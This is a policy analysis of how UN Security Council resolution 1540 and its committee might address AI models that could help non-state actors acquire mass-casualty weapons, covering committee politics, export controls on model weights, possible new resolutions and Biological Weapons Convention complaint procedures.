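According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a report by November 2025, more than 21 years after resolution 1540 was adopted. Complying is harder than reporting, because the resolution also requires every state to control exports. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, notes that six of the eleven members of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN have passed national export control laws, which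 suggests that the other five still have none. States could be just as slow to carry out a new duty on AI.

The committee also works by consensus, which slows even small decisions. Its group of experts needs its proposals approved under a no-objection procedure, so one member can stop the experts from attending a conference. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) describes a long dispute over this rule. The United States wants less oversight of the experts, while Russia insists that they act under the committee's strict direction. In mid-March 2026 the group had only six of its nine experts, and the committee had no chair because members were still negotiating who would lead the Council's committees.

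The committee's annual programme of work is another example. Laura Navalta, who works on the committee for Britain, told UNODA's newsletter that six revisions of the previous year's draft had failed to win agreement. Members adopted the 2026 programme after a single draft, partly because Britain had avoided subjects they might disagree on. Avoiding those subjects was a sensible way to get the committee working again, but the same approach would make it difficult to introduce a new subject such as AI models.

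### Technology in the committee's work

Neither resolution 1540 nor resolution 2663, which renewed the committee's mandate in 2022, mentions AI. But in paragraph 14 of resolution 2663, the Council calls on states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account when they carry out resolution 1540. In paragraph 15, it asks the committee to take note of how non-state actors might exploit such advances. Punzi traces both provisions to a 2016 resolution. Paragraph 14 encourages governments to consider AI but does not clearly oblige them to, because the Council "calls upon" states and does not "decide" that they must act.

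Even this general language was contentious. Members were negotiating the renewal at the same time as a comprehensive review of how states had implemented the resolution, and they took more than two months to agree on the review's final report. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) notes that one dispute was over how to refer to new and emerging technologies, and that Russia was particularly active in trying to weaken the text. The recommendations they agreed on were fairly general.

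After the vote, several members spoke about technology anyway. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) records India's warning that new technologies were increasing access to weapons. China emphasised developing countries' right to use technology peacefully, as it later did in the debates on AI.

Some members have since raised AI by name. In a statement on the committee's work, apparently from March 2023, the UAE Mission to the UN warned that AI could help terrorists and other non-state actors obtain or build mass-casualty weapons. If that date is right, the Council heard this warning about four months before its first meeting on AI. Counting only the AI meetings therefore understates how often members have raised the danger. In March 2026 Britain's representative, Jennifer MacNaughtan, said in *Resolution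 1540 remains as important to international security today* that the spread of advanced technologies had made the threat "more acute".

The committee has been slower to take up AI, and its chair's November 2025 report to the Council did not mention it. Most of the recent work on AI and the resolution has come from UN staff and academics. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* describes a British university initiative, begun in September 2025, that brings together specialists in AI, export controls and weapons risks. The initiative's June 2026 symposium could not fill the main gaps in the resolution, but participants discussed subjects close to them: AI, technology that crosses borders without physical shipment, and services that customers rent online.

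### A group that asks an AI model for help

Suppose an extremist group in one country buys a subscription to a commercial AI model. A company in a second country developed the model and runs it on rented servers in a third. Over several weeks, the group asks the model which organism to use for a biological weapon, what equipment it needs and why its cultures keep dying.

The government of the country where the group is acting has the clearest duties. It must have and enforce laws against developing or attempting to develop a biological weapon, regardless of whether the group learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a biologist. It must also control dangerous organisms and sensitive equipment, which might stop the group even if the model answered every question. But the resolution does not define an attempt. Some legal systems require a substantial step towards the crime, so a court there might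 regard the group's early questions as mere preparation.

The developer's government must not support the group, but a private company selling it a subscription is not state support. Paragraph 2 is more relevant, because it requires laws against assisting in the development of a weapon. The AI company is an "entity" that does not act for a state, so these laws should apply to it. It is unclear whether assistance has to be deliberate. Criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know something about the crime, so a company that kept serving the group after its staff realized what the group was doing would be in a much worse legal position than one whose software had answered without anybody noticing.

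Export controls might also apply, since the model's answers cross a border and many governments treat sending controlled technical information abroad as an export. However, the Australia Group, through which about forty governments coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items, exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. A model's answers may draw mostly on published work, so they could escape control even if a clear explanation of that work was what the model's users had lacked.

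Resolution 1540 does not specifically require the developer's government to make the company:

- test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them;
- check who its customers are;
- block certain requests;
- report suspicious ones to the authorities.

It also does not specifically require the third country to make the owner of the servers check how customers use them. Paragraph 3 mentions controls on services such as finance and transport, but only those related to exports of controlled items. A government could argue that the general duty to establish effective controls against proliferation also covers AI models and computing services. Another could reject that reading, and the committee could settle the matter only if all fifteen members agreed.

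A government could bring some models within the resolution by adding them to its own control list. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run a copy of it. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, which had exempted models whose weights were already public. If the group in the example had downloaded one of those models, the developer would have had no account to close and no record of the questions.

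### Routes to a decision

The Council could deal with these omissions in several ways, which differ in how much agreement they need and what they would change.

| Route | Agreement needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The committee issues a voluntary guide on AI, or covers AI in its 2027 review | No objection from any of the fifteen members | Advice to governments, but no new duties |
| A resolution adds AI to the committee's tasks | Nine votes and no veto | The committee has to deal with AI; states' duties stay the same |
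| A Chapter VII resolution on AI-aided acquisition | Nine votes and no veto | New binding duties for all states |
| An Article 39 finding that a use of AI threatens the peace | Nine votes and no veto, normally as part of a resolution | No new duties by itself, but it allows the Council to impose them |
| A resolution on human control over nuclear use | Nine votes and no veto | A shared principle, or a binding rule if the Council decides on one |

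A voluntary guide would oblige nobody to do anything, but it may not be the easiest of these options to adopt. A single elected member can block a guide, whereas a binding resolution can pass with six members abstaining. Guides are also slow to produce. The Council encouraged the committee to develop them in resolution 2663, and the committee approved the first, on export controls, almost three years later. If the committee started a guide to AI now and took as long, it would finish in the autumn of 2029.

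The comprehensive review due by December 2027 is a better opportunity, because members already have to discuss how well the resolution is working. The committee agreed in December 2025 on how to conduct the review and asked governments to update its country-by-country tables by the end of May 2026. It could still ask governments whether their laws cover AI services that help someone make a weapon. The answers would show whether states already read the resolution as covering those services, and would give the Council some evidence on whether it needs a new rule.

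Changing the committee's mandate would require a resolution. In 2022 Mexico, which then chaired the committee, proposed an annex setting out the role of the experts. Russia objected and circulated a rival draft that would have renewed the mandate without substantive changes. Mexico dropped the annex and softened a passage on women's participation, and the Council adopted the revised text unanimously. The United States, Britain and Albania expressed disappointment at what had been left out. Sponsors of a text on AI would probably face the same choice between a weak resolution that every member supports and a stronger one that risks a veto. They would also have to start negotiations without a scheduled renewal to prompt them, since the mandate does not expire for another six years.

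A new Chapter VII resolution could do the most. Punzi wants the Council to widen resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on mass-casualty weapons explicitly. She also suggests that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction by spreading deception and political instability. Including that idea would be a mistake, because it would bring propaganda and censorship into a text about weapons and make agreement much less likely.

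A narrower resolution could leave the existing definitions alone and require governments to prohibit anyone from knowingly providing AI or computing services to a person trying to make one of these weapons, and to ensure that developers test their most capable models for this danger. The prohibition would mostly clarify paragraph 2, so it should be easier to accept. The testing duty would be new and would need some way to identify the models it covered. A list of named models would soon be out of date, so a threshold based on what a model can do would probably work better, although governments would have to agree on how to measure those capabilities.

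The Council has already found that the proliferation of these weapons threatens the peace, and such a resolution could treat AI as one means of proliferation. The Council would then not need to find that AI itself threatens the peace, which would avoid much of the argument with Russia about whether AI in general is a security matter.

Proliferation normally means the spread of weapons to those who do not have them, so the Council would probably need a new finding that covered the permanent members' own arsenals before it could make a binding rule on AI in nuclear command. Resolution 984 of 1995 offers a less demanding precedent. Each of the five permanent members had promised, subject to various conditions, not to use nuclear weapons against most states without them, and the Council unanimously took note of their statements. The five could similarly issue statements on human control, and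 the Council could welcome them. None of them would have to reveal how its command system works, but Russia would have to make a commitment that it has so far avoided.

### The objection to Council legislation

Some governments think the Council should not make general laws for all states, however sensible the laws are. They raised this objection at an open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote on resolution 1540. India, not then a member, warned that legislating under Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then an elected member, questioned whether a body of fifteen states, five of them with nuclear weapons and vetoes, should write such rules for everybody else.

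Supporters replied that the existing treaties dealt mainly with what states did, which left a gap in the law, and that terrorists might acquire a weapon before governments could negotiate a new treaty. Algeria, also an elected member, agreed that the Charter gives the Council no general power to legislate, but thought the urgency of the threat and the lack of binding rules justified legislating in this case. The sponsors also pointed out that each government would write its own laws. Pakistan still had reservations about the Council's authority, but voted for the resolution.

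Parts of this reply apply well to AI. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, but no worldwide treaty requires a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make them. The Council could again set a goal and let governments choose how to achieve it.

The argument from urgency is weaker, because the evidence that AI helps would-be attackers is still mixed. One answer, from Security Council Report, is that a technology's dangers may become fully visible only once it is widely used, when they are harder to contain. That is a good reason to act before an attack, but it could justify a rule on almost any technology. A resolution with an expiry date would be a reasonable compromise, because it would let the Council act early and oblige members to re-examine the evidence before renewing it.

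The objection is also practical, because few countries have companies that train the most capable models. A testing duty would in practice apply to a small number of governments, chiefly the United States and China. Most other states would have little to do at first, so the duty would burden poorer countries less than resolution 1540's controls on borders and laboratories do. But it would achieve very little without American and Chinese support.

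### How a biological complaint fares

The Council also has a role in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention. Besides lacking inspections, the convention has no permanent body to assess scientific developments, as Guterres points out in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Under Article V, states consult one another about suspected problems. A state that then complains to the Council under Article VI should include its evidence. If the Council opens an investigation, all parties have promised to cooperate.

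Russia used both procedures in 2022. It alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. A consultative meeting in Geneva in August and September ended without agreement. In October Russia became the first state to submit a complaint under Article VI. With it, Russia submitted a draft resolution to create a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would investigate and report by the end of November. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

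The Council rejected the draft on 2 November. Only Russia and China voted in favour, leaving it seven votes short of the nine it needed. It would have failed even if the United States, Britain and France had abstained, though their votes against it are sometimes remembered as three vetoes. The vote therefore shows that a complaint needs evidence that persuades countries outside the dispute, but it is a poor test of how a well-supported complaint would fare.

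A well-supported complaint against a permanent member would probably still fail. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which includes the Council's power to investigate. But the Council has rarely applied this rule in recent decades, and both Russia and the United States voted in 2022.

This procedure would poorly suit the case of the extremist group in the earlier example, because Article VI covers breaches by states. Another government could complain that the state where the group operated had failed in its duty under Article IV of the convention to prevent the group's work. The best evidence might be the developer's record of the conversations. The accused state would have to trust a foreign company to produce that record honestly, and Russia or China would almost certainly not trust an American one.

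If a biological or chemical attack is suspected, the UN secretary-general can send investigators at the request of any member state, without a Council vote. This mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, would be more useful than Article VI for establishing whether an attack had taken place. But it does not cover weapons still in development, and a record of someone's questions to an AI model would be most valuable at that stage.

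### The five institutional gaps

In 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation identified five gaps that make it hard for the Council to deal with AI in conflict. Some of these gaps matter more than others for mass-casualty weapons.

The most serious problem is probably the lack of structured access to technical expertise, which members could begin to address without creating a new body. In March, the committee on resolution 1540 had three vacancies in its group of experts. The group's coordinator, Luiz Carlos de Faria, has a strong background in nuclear engineering, inspections and export controls. If members filled one of the vacancies with someone who understands both biology and AI models, the committee would have its own adviser on the subject, though any member could object to the candidate.

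The Center also found that the Council does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries. This matters less for the threat from terrorists, who could use a model almost anywhere, than for a country such as North Korea, where AI might help the government evade the sanctions the Council imposed over its weapons programme.

The third gap is attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an act. Security Council Report explains that investigators who trace a cyberattack to a particular device may still not know who ordered it. A commercial AI service can at least keep records of an account, though the account holder's name may be false. Better attribution would help the Council respond to an attack but would do little to prevent one.

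The fourth gap the Center identifies is the uncertain relation between AI and Article 39. This gap hinders a rule on terrorists less than a rule on nuclear command, because the finding in resolution 1540 already covers the spread of weapons to terrorists.

Finally, the Center says that the Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work. It expects such uses to be less contentious than regulating military AI. In November 2025 UNODA proposed one for resolution 1540, an AI tool to help governments identify controlled goods and detect signs of proliferation, and in mid-2026 it was still looking for partners and money. The tool could help a customs service with few specialists, but it would work only on shipments and items that governments already control, so it would not stop someone from using a model to learn how to grow a pathogen.

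The Center concludes that the Council mostly has the bodies and procedures it needs to deal with AI but lacks the political will to adapt them. This is only partly right for biological and chemical weapons. The committee, the experts and the reporting system exist, but the resolution they administer gives governments no specific duties concerning AI developers or computing companies. More briefings and better expertise could help members write those duties. Until they do, the committee can advise a government to regulate AI models but cannot cite a clear obligation to do so.
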